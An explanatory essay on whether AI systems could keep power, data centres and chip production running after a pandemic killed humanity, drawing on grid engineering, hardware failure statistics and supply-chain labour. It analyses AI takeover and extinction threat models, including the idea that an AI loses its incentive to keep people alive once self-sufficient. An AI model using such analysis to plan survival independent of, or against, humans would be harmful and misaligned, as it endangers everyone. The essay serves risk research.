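# Could AI rebuild and run industry without people after a biological catastrophe?

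## The question and its background

Artificial intelligence is software that depends on computer chips, the buildings that house them, the power stations that supply their electricity, and the mines and factories that provide the materials and parts for all of these. People operate and repair nearly all of this equipment. Researchers who study the risks of AI have begun to ask what would happen to the equipment, and to the AI running on it, if a biological catastrophe killed those people but left the machines intact.

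A pandemic is the natural scenario for this question because disease kills people without damaging machinery, whereas a nuclear war would destroy both. If a pandemic killed everyone, or nearly everyone, it would leave behind intact power stations, data centres full of working computers, and warehouses of spare parts. The AI systems on those computers might keep the power on, repair what broke and eventually make new chips, robots and power stations. If they could, something like an industrial economy would continue without people. Otherwise, the AI systems would stop running within days or perhaps years.

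In *Self-sufficient AI* (January 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, proposed forecasting when an AI population could survive, reproduce and grow without humans. She is interested in the date because it bears on the risk of extinction. An AI that needs people to keep running has a reason not to kill them all, and it loses that reason once it can run without them. A more philosophical question is whether machines that carried on without people would be a successor to humanity or just a leftover.

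### What AI runs on

Companies train and run AI models mainly in data centres, which are buildings full of computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) that data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, or 1.5% of world demand. That is an average draw of about 55 gigawatts. An ordinary data centre draws 10 to 25 megawatts. A large AI centre can draw more than 100 megawatts, as much as 100,000 households. The largest one under construction could use as much electricity as 2 million households do.

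Keeping the computers running would take working pumps, chillers and batteries as well as electricity, because so much power is packed into a small space. By 2027 a single rack, a cabinet about the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, and the cooling system would have to remove as much heat as 30 gas boilers produce. The load can also jump or fall by more than half its rated capacity within a second, so operators install batteries to smooth the swings.

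Most data centre operators prefer to connect to the public grid, the network of power stations, transmission lines and transformers. Some American developers, facing long waits for a connection, are pushing ahead with gas-fired generators on their own sites, and the IEA thinks such plants may supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030. A data centre with its own generators could keep running after the grid collapsed for as long as pipeline gas kept arriving.

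The chips have the longest supply chain. Cotra lists the main steps: mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching circuits into the wafers with lithography machines (which print patterns using light), putting up a building for the finished chips, and building a power source to run them. The research group AI Impacts points out that only a few firms can carry out each step of chipmaking, and that they are in different parts of the world. The phrase *AI production chain* covers this whole sequence, from the mines and chip factories to the power plants and data centres.

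In 2026 the supply chain was short of parts even with a full human workforce. The IEA describes a supply crunch in gas turbines and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips. It expects the memory shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. AI systems left with the existing stock would probably find few spares of the items that are hardest to make.

Machines already do much of the physical work in factories. The International Federation of Robotics, in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), counts a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than the year before. But a typical industrial robot stands in one spot and repeats one job. Running industry without people would require general-purpose robots, which can do many different physical jobs in places built for people, and these are scarce. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't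 Need Humans?* (Asterisk, 2026), a discussion with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra estimated that the output of humanoid robots was in the thousands or tens of thousands, and agreed that they were not yet very useful.

People fill the gaps. Lee describes how a specialised robot usually does most of a task while a person carries parts to it, unloads the self-driving truck, or fixes the machine when it breaks. Further from the data centre, people work in mines, fell timber and climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable. Cotra guesses that sustaining the current AI population takes tens of millions of workers. In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she writes that removing the humans from any major sector of the economy would cut its output by 100%. The same was true in the year 1000. A modern farm has far better machines than a medieval one, but it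 would still harvest nothing without farmers.

### Four levels of difficulty

"Keeping things running" can mean several different tasks, some much harder than others. A pump that circulates cooling water through a data centre can serve as an example.

*Endurance* is how long surviving machines keep working without repair. A pump, for example, runs until a bearing wears out or the power fails. Endurance requires no intelligence, and engineers can estimate it from how such equipment usually behaves.

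*Upkeep* means keeping existing equipment working with repairs and with stored or salvaged parts. Replacing a worn bearing, for example, requires noticing the wear, finding another bearing in a storeroom or in an identical pump across town, and fitting it. This takes a mobile robot with reasonably dexterous hands, but not a bearing factory. Upkeep can go on for a long time, but it uses up a stock of parts that nobody is replenishing, and it fails early if some part has no substitute.

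*Recovery* means restarting or rebuilding systems that have already failed. By now the pump has stopped, the servers have shut themselves down to avoid overheating, and the local grid is dead. Many things are broken at once, and the tools for repairing them need electricity, which is out. If every computer that runs the AI is off, no repair can begin unless a machine turns back on by itself, as one wired to a solar panel might at sunrise.

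*Self-sufficiency* is the highest level on the scale. The machines mine ore and make steel, bearings and pumps. They also make the chips they run on and the robots that do all this work, and they can keep doing this indefinitely.

The order usually holds, but it can fail when the scale changes. An AI might fail at the upkeep of a continental grid within a week, yet still manage to recover on a small site with its own solar panels and a few robots.

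### Self-sufficient on the day, or able to recover later

Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems and the physical infrastructure that supports them: the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and robots that can build and maintain that industry. The population is self-sufficient if, were every human to suddenly drop dead, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely", meaning until they approach hard physical limits. She proposed this concept as a replacement for "artificial general intelligence", which she considers too vague to argue about productively.

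The AIs would have to make copies of themselves, which requires more than surviving. Cotra suggests that they could at first fit more copies onto the same hardware by making their own code more efficient. Those gains would run out, and further growth would require more quartz, chip factories and power stations. Over a long enough period, the AIs would also have to find new materials as old sources ran out, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and guard against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. In January 2026, Cotra judged that AI systems clearly could not do this.

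Cotra's definition depends both on what AI is able to do and on which machines companies have already built and put to use. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a similar test for general intelligence in December 2024, but his test assumes the machinery. In the version that Coinlive reported, the AI must be able to continue civilisation by itself if all humans disappear and it has a robot body to work with. Under Cotra's definition, two worlds with identical AI models could differ completely, because robots already build and maintain the power stations in one and people still do in the other.

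Cotra regards this as an advantage of the definition. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own operations as fast as the technology allows, so that deployment would trail ability by no more than a couple of years. Lee doubts this, and expects firms to automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest, since that is cheaper than building a machine to do it. If nobody were left to hire, even the last 1% could stop a production line, and a supply chain that was 99% automated at every step might produce nothing.

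The definition of "self-sufficient" is ambiguous in an important way. Taken literally, it concerns what would happen after people died, so it would include an AI population that lost the grid for ten years, survived on a few solar panels and then rebuilt everything. Cotra partly acknowledges this, writing that AIs without robots for power-station work might struggle to build them quickly enough, but might also find a creative solution. It is clearer to reserve "self-sufficient" for machines that already have everything they need on the day the people die, and to treat later recovery as a separate possibility.

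Much of the disagreement about this scenario comes from confusing whether an AI is self-sufficient on the day of the catastrophe with whether it could become so afterwards. An AI that isn't yet self-sufficient could use what people leave behind while it works towards becoming so. A small group of robots living off salvage would grow if it could build or refurbish more robots each year than it lost to wear. It would then need to learn to make the crucial parts before the salvage ran out. If it lost robots faster than it could replace them, it would shrink. Which of these happens depends on empirical facts about bearings, batteries and robot hands, and can't be settled by the AI's earlier dependence on people.

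A complete halt in production after a biological catastrophe would not prove that AI could never restart industry. Planned Obsolescence uses the term "adequacy" for the first point at which machines could produce anything at all in a sector without people, however slowly. A chip industry well short of adequacy would stop when its workers died, but it might start again twenty years later if AI had spent those years working out how to restart it. AI has no deadline equivalent to starvation, because a stored model loses nothing by being switched off, provided that the storage medium lasts and something is left to switch it on.

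### Conditions that change the answer

"Everyone dies" is a family of scenarios, and the prospects for the machines vary a lot within it.

The answer depends most on the survivors. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American policy research organisation RAND, notes in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Survivors could do the jobs that robots cannot. Cotra imagines an AI population that manages with a thousand unskilled people, who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its directions, while Lee thinks the AIs would need tens of millions of people. Survivors could also refuse to help, want the fuel and spare parts for themselves, or shut the AIs down.

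The outcome also depends on how quickly people die. If everyone died within a day, power stations would keep running at the settings their operators had left. If the deaths were spread over several months, staff could shut plants down in an orderly way and stockpile supplies, and an AI could ask them how things worked. But they might also switch off the data centres to save electricity for hospitals.

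The number of existing robots is a poor guide to how much they could do, because their abilities and locations also matter. Five million machines fixed to factory floors may be less useful than fifty thousand that can walk, drive and open doors. Lee points out that if the AI needs a mineral from Chile, a person or a robot has to be at that particular mine.

Preparation could include stockpiling parts, rehearsing repairs, or installing generators that do not depend on the grid. Preparation need not have a sinister motive. A company that hands data-centre maintenance to robots to cut costs has prepared for the scenario, even if it never considered it.

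Whether an AI caused the catastrophe affects how ready industry would be to run without people, though not how fast a transformer would corrode afterward. A natural pandemic would most likely come when nothing was ready, while an AI that chose the moment could wait until everything was. The question of whether dependence on people would have held the AI back also applies only if the AI caused the catastrophe.

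### The debate

Much of the argument goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long held that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. He wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful enough AI would look at least as deadly as if "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead" in the same second. Jeffrey Heninger replied at AI Impacts that an AI that did this to something like present-day society would probably doom itself, since people run its power stations and make its chips. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how opinions about AI risk diverge, records a stronger version among the optimists, in which some humans survive a collapse but the AI does not. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue the opposite in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on the website for their 2025 book. They say a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would find people merely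 a hindrance, even when building a power plant. A RAND team led by Vermeer concluded in 2025 that AI would find it very hard, though not impossible, to cause extinction, and that to do so it would need, among other things, the ability to carry on without humans. In 2026, Cotra and Lee disagreed by about four decades over when AI will have that ability. These writers are not all discussing the same catastrophe. Yudkowsky's is instant, total and caused by the AI, and Heninger accepts those terms for the sake of argument, while Vermeer doubts that the deaths would be total. Cotra and Lee mostly discuss when machines will be able to carry on without people, and say much less about whether machines left alone before then could still develop that ability.

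## How long power and computers last without people

Electricity would probably fail before anything else AI depends on. A chip can sit in a warehouse for years and still work, but many power stations need someone to attend to them several times a day. A station that could run by itself for weeks might still stop within a day, because stations on a grid depend on one another.

### How a grid stays in balance

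A grid stores very little electricity, so its power stations must generate almost exactly as much as customers are using at each moment. Most large generators are rotating machines that turn in step, producing alternating current at 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. If customers draw more power than the stations supply, all the machines slow down together and the frequency falls. If customers draw less, the machines speed up and it rises. Automatic governors correct small errors by changing the flow of steam, gas or water. For larger errors, control-room staff start or stop power stations, or cut customers off, as they did in Texas in February 2021 when a winter storm left the state short of power (Crump, 2022, *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?*). If the frequency strays too far, generators disconnect automatically to avoid damage, which can make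 the imbalance worse.

Voltage must also stay within limits, which is harder when demand is low because a long high-voltage line carrying little power tends to push the voltage up. Operators lower it by switching on shunt reactors, which are large coils, and by adjusting the power stations. During the 2020 lockdowns, daytime demand in New York fell lower than one veteran operator had ever seen. *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026), by NYISO, the state's grid operator, describes staff turning their attention to holding the voltage down.

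Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025 after the voltage on their grids rose too high. The ENTSO-E Expert Panel's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) lists lightly loaded lines among several interacting causes. As the voltage rose, generators disconnected to protect themselves, and each disconnection removed some of the equipment that had been holding the voltage down. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that more than 2.5 gigawatts were lost in about 78 seconds, after which both national grids collapsed. The automatic defences worked as designed, but they were built mainly to handle a shortage of power. About 42% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity, which could have helped lower the voltage, was disconnected, and staff had no time to reconnect it manually.

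Without human demand, gas and reservoir water would last longer, and data centres could use the electricity that homes and offices no longer needed. But somebody or something would have to keep adjusting the voltage as demand fell. If everyone died at once, demand might fall slowly at first, since refrigerators, heaters and street lights would stay on.

### Power stations without staff

No one has tested how long a whole grid would run without people. One of the more detailed estimates is *When the zombies take over how long till the electricity fails*, an answer to a newspaper reader's question that covers the main types of power station in the United States and Canada. Una, who wrote it, is an engineer who had spent many months in power-station control rooms and also asked nuclear operators and pipeline experts. The figures are informed guesses from a time when coal supplied half of American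 electricity.

Coal plants would stop first. Workers on bulldozers push coal from an outdoor pile onto a conveyor, which fills bunkers above the burners. The bunkers hold roughly 8 to 24 hours of fuel, though output might begin to drop after two to four hours. Operators also have to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours on average, for example when the steam is too hot or the ash system needs flushing. Una expects many unattended coal plants to trip (shut down automatically and disconnect from the grid) within 12 to 18 hours. National Geographic, in its own zombie exercise, estimates that fossil-fuel plants would last 24 hours or less once their fuel supply stops.

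Gas turbines need less attention. Una worked at a plant with simple turbines that ran for three days at a time while operators did little more than lower the output at night and raise it in the morning. Combined-cycle plants, which also use the turbine's heat to make steam, have more parts and might last a day or two. The weak point is fuel, because most gas plants store little or none on site. The experts Una consulted expected pipelines to hold their pressure for one to three days. Some pipeline equipment runs on electricity, so a blackout could cut off gas to plants that might otherwise have restored power. A data centre with its own gas generators would face the same fuel limit.

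A nuclear reactor can run for 500 days or more between refuellings, and its control systems correct minor faults. But the operators Una asked thought an unattended plant might last a few days to a week, as long as nothing happened that required an operator's response. Reactors also generally shut down when the surrounding grid fails. The fuel continues to give off heat after shutdown, so the plant still needs electricity to run its cooling pumps. Diesel generators can supply it until they run out of fuel.

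Hydroelectric plants last longest without people among the conventional sources. Their reservoirs may hold weeks or months of water, and they have relatively few controls. Una expects most plants in good condition to run for days or weeks.

Wind and solar farms need no fuel deliveries and few daily staff, although technicians must visit to repair gearboxes and electronics. They usually stop when the grid fails. Most solar farm inverters, which turn the panels' direct current into alternating current, match the grid's voltage and frequency and switch off when the grid goes down. A farm with batteries and "grid-forming" inverters can set its own voltage and frequency and run alone. It could last for years, producing less as inverters failed and batteries wore out.

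The grid would fail before its sturdiest stations. Una guesses that scattered blackouts would begin after four to six hours and that most of the United States and Canada would be dark within 24 hours, apart from a few areas near hydroelectric dams. By the end of a week, only a few abandoned sites would still have electricity. Coal's share of generation has fallen a long way since that estimate, which removes some of the earliest failures. But the Iberian grid went down in less than two minutes with its staff on duty. For a large grid with no people and no AI in control, a day or two seems a reasonable estimate, and a week seems optimistic.

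A grid that survived the first week would still need the trees near its power lines trimmed. Hackaday's *The 2003 Northeast Blackout and the Harsh Lessons of Grid Failures* (2023) traces that blackout partly to high-voltage lines shorting out on foliage. Without trimming, such faults would become more common each growing season.

### Restarting a dead grid

Most large power stations need electricity before they can generate any. A coal plant has to run fans, pumps and conveyors, and a large gas turbine needs a motor to spin it up to speed. After a total blackout, operators begin with a station, often hydroelectric, that can start from its own batteries or a small diesel engine. This is called a *black start*. They use the first station to energise a line to a second one, then connect customers a block at a time, raising generation to match each block. They build several of these small live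 grids, called islands, then synchronise and join them, or they draw power from a neighbouring grid that is still working.

Spain used power from France and Morocco to help restart its grid after the blackout. Power Magazine reports that attempts to restart the grid from within failed in at least six areas, including Galicia and Andalucía, and that operators had to re-energise those areas from adjoining zones. Some black-start units were hard to start, phone systems failed at power stations and local network companies, and uncontrollable solar output disturbed restarted sections of the grid that were not yet connected to the rest. Restoring power took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, even with a full workforce and no significant damage.

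After a worldwide failure, no neighbouring grid would have power to help with a restart. Time would also be short, because the switches and communication links in a dead grid run on backup batteries. The Expert Panel recommended at least 24 hours of independent backup for communications, and some equipment evidently has less. An AI might therefore have about a day to restart a grid remotely. After that, a robot would probably have to bring a power source to the substations.

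After the 2003 blackout, operators restarted part of the north-eastern grid from a section in western New York that was still supplying nearly 6,000 megawatts. Una points out that this section was still running only because people had disconnected it from the collapsing system in time.

### When the staff die over weeks

NERC (2020), the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, described COVID-19 as a "people" event. It warned of a shortage of critical staff, delayed maintenance, and trouble keeping control rooms running. Because illness spreads over weeks, operators have time to prepare.

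In New York, 37 people moved into trailers at two control centres on 23 March 2020 and stayed for about eight weeks. Thirty-one were grid operators, and the rest were managers, facilities staff and caterers. One centre worked the day shift and the other the night shift. *Best Practices for Control Centers to Limit the Spread of the Coronavirus*, from PJM, which runs the grid in another part of the United States, recommended deciding in advance what would trigger such a move. Some companies also reduced the number of people in the control room by having staff at home do tasks that needed no licence, according to NERC's *Pandemic Response* (2021).

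Power stations needed a wider range of people. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, reported in September 2020 that all plants considered their operators essential, and many also included maintenance workers, chemists, fuel handlers and engineers. Some plants housed two shifts in a hotel for 14 days while two more shifts waited at home to replace them. Under earlier emergency plans, a plant might isolate its staff once it had lost 40% of its control-room operators or 20% of its instrument technicians. Those thresholds suggest that managers expected serious trouble well before they lost all their staff.

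COVID-19 was a mild test compared with this scenario. Worldwide electricity demand typically fell by about 10%, and the isolated crews could rely on outsiders for food, fuel and medical tests. Still, the New York case shows that a few dozen people can run the control rooms for a large state if others keep the power stations going. Much of their work is watching screens, talking to power stations and operating switches remotely. An AI with access to the same systems might be able to take over that work, but it could not load coal or trim trees through them.

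Una thinks the power could stay on much longer if some staff survived and had time to plan. Operators would split the grid into islands, stop supplying empty districts and disable alarms that might shut a plant down unnecessarily. A coal plant's stock, which typically lasts 45 to 60 days, could last six months at reduced output. Nuclear plants might run for a year or more before refuelling, which takes many specialists, and hydroelectric plants could run until an essential part wore out. If the last workers shut the plants down in an orderly way, they would leave black-start batteries charged, which would make any later recovery easier.

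### The argument between Jurkovic and Gwern

In a 2024 online exchange, the AI researcher Nikola Jurkovic argued that an AI that simply killed everyone would also destroy itself, because electricity and other infrastructure would fail soon afterwards. The essayist Gwern replied that nuclear and hydroelectric plants could run on their own for weeks or months, and that solar panels and radioisotope generators (the nuclear batteries in some spacecraft) would last indefinitely. Gwern added that AIs could control internet-connected equipment, shut parts of the grid down carefully and stockpile energy beforehand, and that they would need only one working site to rebuild from.

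Jurkovic explained that by "soon" he meant days or weeks, and conceded that months were plausible. He still thought that if he were running on a computer and controlled 10,000 robots, it would be hard to survive more than a few years and eventually make new chips. Gwern answered that the AIs would have a planet full of chips and might not need to make any for decades.

Engineering estimates for the grid favour Jurkovic's first answer, and he perhaps conceded too much. An unattended hydroelectric plant might well run for weeks, but the nuclear operators Una consulted expected their plants to last days to a week, and the network connecting the plants would probably fail sooner. Radioisotope generators are durable, but the kind used on Mars rovers produces only about 100 watts, and a single top AI chip can draw around 1,000.

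But Gwern's case doesn't require a continental grid. A data centre beside a dam, or one with its own solar farm, might keep running after every city had lost power. A nearby nuclear reactor would be less dependable unless its owners had built it to run without the grid and an AI could respond to its alarms. Even then, it would need new fuel after a year or two. If at least one such site kept its power, how long the AI lasted would depend on how quickly the equipment in the data centre failed.

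### Inside the data centre

An ordinary data centre has batteries for the first minutes of a power cut and diesel generators that then take over, typically with fuel for a day or two. Servers can also overheat within minutes if the cooling pumps stop. Smaller temperature changes can affect their speed. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training an AI model on 16,000 chips, reports that training speed varied by 1% to 2% over the day because of midday heat.

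Communications between sites would fail with the power. *The consequences of large scale blackouts* notes that telecommunications depend entirely on electricity, so surviving data centres might be unable to reach one another. Networks inside a data centre are more reliable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from the Chinese company Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between servers and their nearest switches failed each month, as did 0.051% of those switches, or about 0.7% and 0.6% a year. Hard drives fail slightly more often. Backblaze (2026), a storage company, reports that 1.36% of its more than 344,000 drives failed in 2025. At that rate, about 71% would still work after 25 years, though Backblaze keeps adding new drives and an ageing stock would probably do worse. An AI could guard against disk failures by keeping copies of itself on many disks.

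How long the chips would last is harder to judge, because most published figures count interruptions to a training run. Training usually needs every chip at once, so one fault can stop thousands of them. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day at Meta, or a little less than one per server per year. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the most common type of AI chip.) Memory on the GPUs caused 23% of the interruptions and cooling only 0.3%, but people were maintaining the cooling. The paper does not list power supplies as a separate category.

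Many of these interruptions leave the chip usable. *Leto* (2026) separates faults that clear when the job restarts from those that require a reset, a repair or a replacement, and describes how newer hardware can stop using a faulty section of memory and keep running. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) reports that in one GPU cluster at the Chinese company ByteDance, software accounted for 46% of fault tickets, hardware for 41%, and the building or its environment for 13%. An AI could deal with many software faults without any physical work. Silent errors, in which a chip keeps running but gives wrong answers, are harder to deal with. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 such interruptions to seven servers, and engineers spent between several hours and several days on each investigation.

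Estimates for permanent failures vary widely. AI Impacts gives GPUs a lifetime of about five to seven years. Companies often retire them earlier to make room for better ones, so retirement ages don't show when chips stop working. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a cluster from second-hand parts, with 128 GPUs of a model first sold in 2018, and ran it for a year. One GPU, five ordinary processors and two network cards failed permanently, which *DumpsterCluster* reports as a yearly device failure rate of 6.25%. Resets fixed the other 50 of the 58 incidents. The sample is favourable because the team had stress-tested the GPUs first and removed the weak ones.

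Without repairs, processor failures might matter more than GPU failures. Each server in that cluster had eight GPUs, so five processor failures would have idled 40 of the 128 GPUs if each had permanently disabled a different server.

A longer record comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analyses 19,319 of its older GPUs, of which 4,220 failed. That is about 3.5% a year over seven years, and somewhat more after allowing for GPUs that staff removed early. Many of the failures clustered around three and a half years, and *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) describes three rounds of rework on the machine. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites much higher hardware failure rates on IBM's AI clusters, 2%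 to 5% a month, with many faults requiring a repair by the vendor.

Servers might even last longer without people around. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed container with 864 servers off the Orkney Islands and left it there for two years. The servers failed at one-eighth the rate of those on land. The engineers suspected this was because they had filled the container with dry nitrogen, which is less corrosive than air, and because nobody was inside to bump the equipment. Few data centres are filled with nitrogen, and an ordinary building without maintenance would slowly let in dust and damp.

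### Ten thousand chips on a solar farm

Suppose a site has 10,000 AI chips, its own solar farm and batteries, and no robots to make repairs. If a fraction *f* of the working chips fails each year, the number left after *t* years is 10,000 × (1 − *f*)<sup>*t*</sup>. The first three columns of results below use the rate from Titan, the rate from Cao and colleagues, and the lower of the two IBM rates. All three assume the rate stays constant, every failure is permanent, and power and cooling never fail.

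The last column drops the assumption about power and cooling. It divides the site into 100 blocks of 100 chips, and each block has its own panels, batteries, power supplies and cooling. It assumes a 10% chance each year that a block's shared equipment fails for good. This rate is illustrative, not measured.

| Years | 3.5% of chips fail a year | 6.25% a year | 2% a month | 6.25% a year, and 10% of blocks |
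|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,650 | 9,380 | 7,850 | 8,440 |
| 5 | 8,370 | 7,240 | 2,980 | 4,280 |
| 15 | 5,860 | 3,800 | 260 | 780 |
| 25 | 4,100 | 1,990 | 20 | 140 |

The results for 15 and 25 years are extrapolations, since even Titan ran for only seven. The failure rate could rise as the chips wear, or fall in good conditions. Sealing Microsoft's servers in nitrogen cut their failure rate to one-eighth. If it did the same for the 6.25% rate used here, about 8,200 chips would still work after 25 years. An AI could also keep most of the chips switched off as spares, which should slow some kinds of wear, and turn them on through software as others failed.

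The batteries would probably wear out before the solar panels. If the panels lose 0.5% of their output a year (another assumption), they will still produce 88% as much after 25 years. If the batteries lasted 15 years, the AI would run only in daylight after that.

A site divided into blocks with separate power and cooling is much less likely to stop completely than one that relies on a single cooling system. Suppose one central cooling system served all 10,000 chips and had the same 10% yearly chance of failing for good. The average number of running chips would be the same as in the last column, but after 25 years there would be a 93% chance that nothing was running. With 100 independent blocks, the chance that at least one still had power and cooling would be more than 99.9%. The true chance would be lower, because a hailstorm or a design fault could disable many blocks together, but dividing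 the site would still help.

A surviving block would have about 20 working chips left. That may be enough to run a capable model, though not to train one. Cao and colleagues ran a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on 16 of their old GPUs, at about 190 words or word fragments a second.

Without repairs, a well-designed site could plausibly run some AI for decades, while a typical data centre would shut down within days. Even the well-designed site would waste most of its hardware. In the last column's scenario, about 3,000 working chips would be sitting in blocks without power or cooling after 15 years. Something would have to unplug them and carry them to another block before they could be used again.

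## How many people AI's hardware still depends on

In a data centre today, a human technician has to unplug a chip from a dead rack and carry it to a working one. Many more people made the chip, the rack and the cable, and nobody seems to have counted them. In her discussion with Lee, Cotra said she wanted a map of the whole AI production chain, showing how many people "could drop dead today without affecting the AIs". Companies and governments publish enough figures to fill in parts of that map, with the best coverage for mining.

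### Mines

Chipmaking needs unusually pure quartz. The US Geological Survey's fact sheet *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)* (2026) defines high-purity quartz as having less than 100 parts per million of impurities, and lists two American producers in 2025, both near Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Semiconductor Digest, a trade magazine, estimates that these two companies supply about 95% of the world's purest grade. Wafer makers need it mainly for crucibles, the bowls in which they melt silicon before drawing it out as a crystal. An impure bowl would contaminate the melt. A crucible lasts only 300 to 400 hours, according to the investment firm Konvoy, so wafer makers need a steady supply.

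Few people seem to do this work. Spruce Pine had about 2,000 residents in 2024, according to Hunterbrook's *We've Got a Lot of People Killed Here*. One of the two companies cut 20 to 30 jobs when it closed a plant at nearby Altapass, according to Kay's *The Quartz Corporation closes plant at Altapass*. Producing rare-earth metals, which go into the magnets of motors and hard drives, also takes few workers. American rare-earth mines and mills employed 670 people in the latest year, up from 293 four years earlier (USGS 2026).

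Iron ore comes from much larger operations, where driverless trucks are now common. The number in use in mines of all kinds worldwide rose from 2,080 in July 2024 to 3,832 in July 2025, according to Mining Technology, which expected nearly 5,000 by the end of 2030. That forecast already looks too low. The Chinese supplier CiDi had shipped more than 1,900 by August 2026, as Gonzalez reported in *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales* (2026). Its competitor EACON reports delivering more than 3,000, and Skillings reports that Komatsu's 1,000th very large driverless truck is now in operation. Together these counts come to nearly 6,000, though some trucks may have been retired or counted more than once.

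Gudai-Darri, an Australian iron ore mine that began production in 2022, shows how much work automation still leaves to people. *Gudai-Darri*, a description of the mine by its owner, Rio Tinto, lists 26 driverless haul trucks, five driverless drills, self-driving water carts and trains, and a robotic laboratory that tests the ore. Staff monitor the trucks and drills from Perth, 1,500 kilometres away. The mine still needed about 600 permanent workers when it opened, according to International Mining's *Rio Tinto details technology leaps at Gudai-Darri upon official opening*. A truck that runs day and night would need perhaps four or five drivers, so automating the 26 trucks probably removed the need for 100 to 130 workers, far fewer than the mine still employed.

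Trucks were easier to automate because they repeat the same routes in a controlled place. Drilling, blasting and equipment maintenance are less predictable, according to Evans in *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce*. An expert Evans interviewed expects underground mines to remain only partly autonomous for the foreseeable future. Machines are starting to take over some of these tasks. In September 2026 the Swedish company Sandvik unveiled a concept drill with no cabin and a robotic arm that changes the drill's bits and hammers, according to Singh (2026) in *Autonomous Mining Equipment*. An AI could probably replace the people watching screens in Perth, but it would have more trouble replacing the mechanics who maintain the equipment.

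### From quartz to finished chips

Furnaces turn quartz into silicon metal, chemical plants purify it, and other plants grow it into large crystals and saw these into wafers. A few operators in a control room can run much of this equipment, as in a power station. Other people change the crucibles, clean the furnaces, unload gas and acid, and repair leaks. Globaia's *AI Backbone* (2026), a map of the AI industry, notes that every modern chip relies on a small set of suppliers for these materials, so losing even a small workforce could greatly affect chip production.

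One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on AI chips. To produce the light each machine prints with, a laser vaporises droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, according to Globaia. Engineers have to replace the mirror that collects this light because tin slowly fouls it. ASML has more than 40,000 employees and stations service engineers at its customers' factories because it is expensive for a machine to stop. Its suppliers employ many more people, who make lenses, lasers, vacuum pumps and thousands of other parts.

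Chip factories are highly automated. Vehicles on overhead rails carry sealed boxes of wafers between machines, and people rarely touch a wafer. Lee supposes that machines already do most of the routine work, and that people remain because equipment sometimes breaks, including at night. Yet TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, has more than 80,000 employees. The industry will need another million skilled workers by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor industry faces critical talent crisis*. Demand for chips has grown faster than automation has raised each worker's output.

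A few factories in other industries go further and run "lights-out", with nobody inside. The best-known belongs to the Japanese company Fanuc, where robots have been building other robots for more than twenty years, unsupervised for up to 30 days at a time. But people still return after each run, and the parts, electricity and replacement tools all come from outside.

After a factory finishes a wafer, other factories cut it into chips, test them and mount them beside their memory on a small circuit board called a substrate. Machines place the chips, while people load materials, investigate defects and keep the machines adjusted. This step also depends on distant workers. Globaia traces the insulating film in the substrates of Nvidia's AI chips back to Brazilian sugar cane. Without that ingredient, people or AI would have to find another way to make the film.

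### Power, freight and data centres

Large transformers, which change the voltage between power stations, transmission lines and data centres, are among the least automated items to make. Manufacturers build them to order, and skilled workers wind the copper coils and assemble the cores largely by hand. A buyer waits 128 to 144 weeks for one, according to *The Machine Behind AI*, an online guide to the supply chain. The number of people a power station needs depends on its type. Companies already run many hydroelectric dams and wind farms remotely and send crews only for repairs, while a coal plant needs people every day.

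Freight is partly automated on land and hardly at all at sea. Rio Tinto's trains carry ore from its mines without drivers. IEA's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports driverless taxis in more than 20 cities, but says that cars able to drive themselves anywhere are not yet in sight. Trucks are at an earlier stage. S&P Global's *The global rise of autonomous trucks and last mile delivery* (2025) describes tests on public roads in Germany and plans for driverless tractors in Estonian freight yards. Even driverless vehicles usually need people to load, unload and refuel them. Merchant ships still carry crews, and the shipping industry counted nearly 1.9 million seafarers in 2021.

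A large data centre typically has only a few dozen to a few hundred permanent staff, including guards, electricians, cooling engineers and the technicians who replace servers. Construction takes far more people than operation, both for data centres and elsewhere in the supply chain. The Gudai-Darri mine supported more than 3,000 jobs during design and construction, five times as many as it needed to operate. Chip factories are harder to build, and McKinsey's *Semiconductors have a big opportunity* describes a shortage in the United States and Europe of tradespeople with experience of building them. An AI population could keep itself running without most builders, but to grow it would need them or robots that could do their work.

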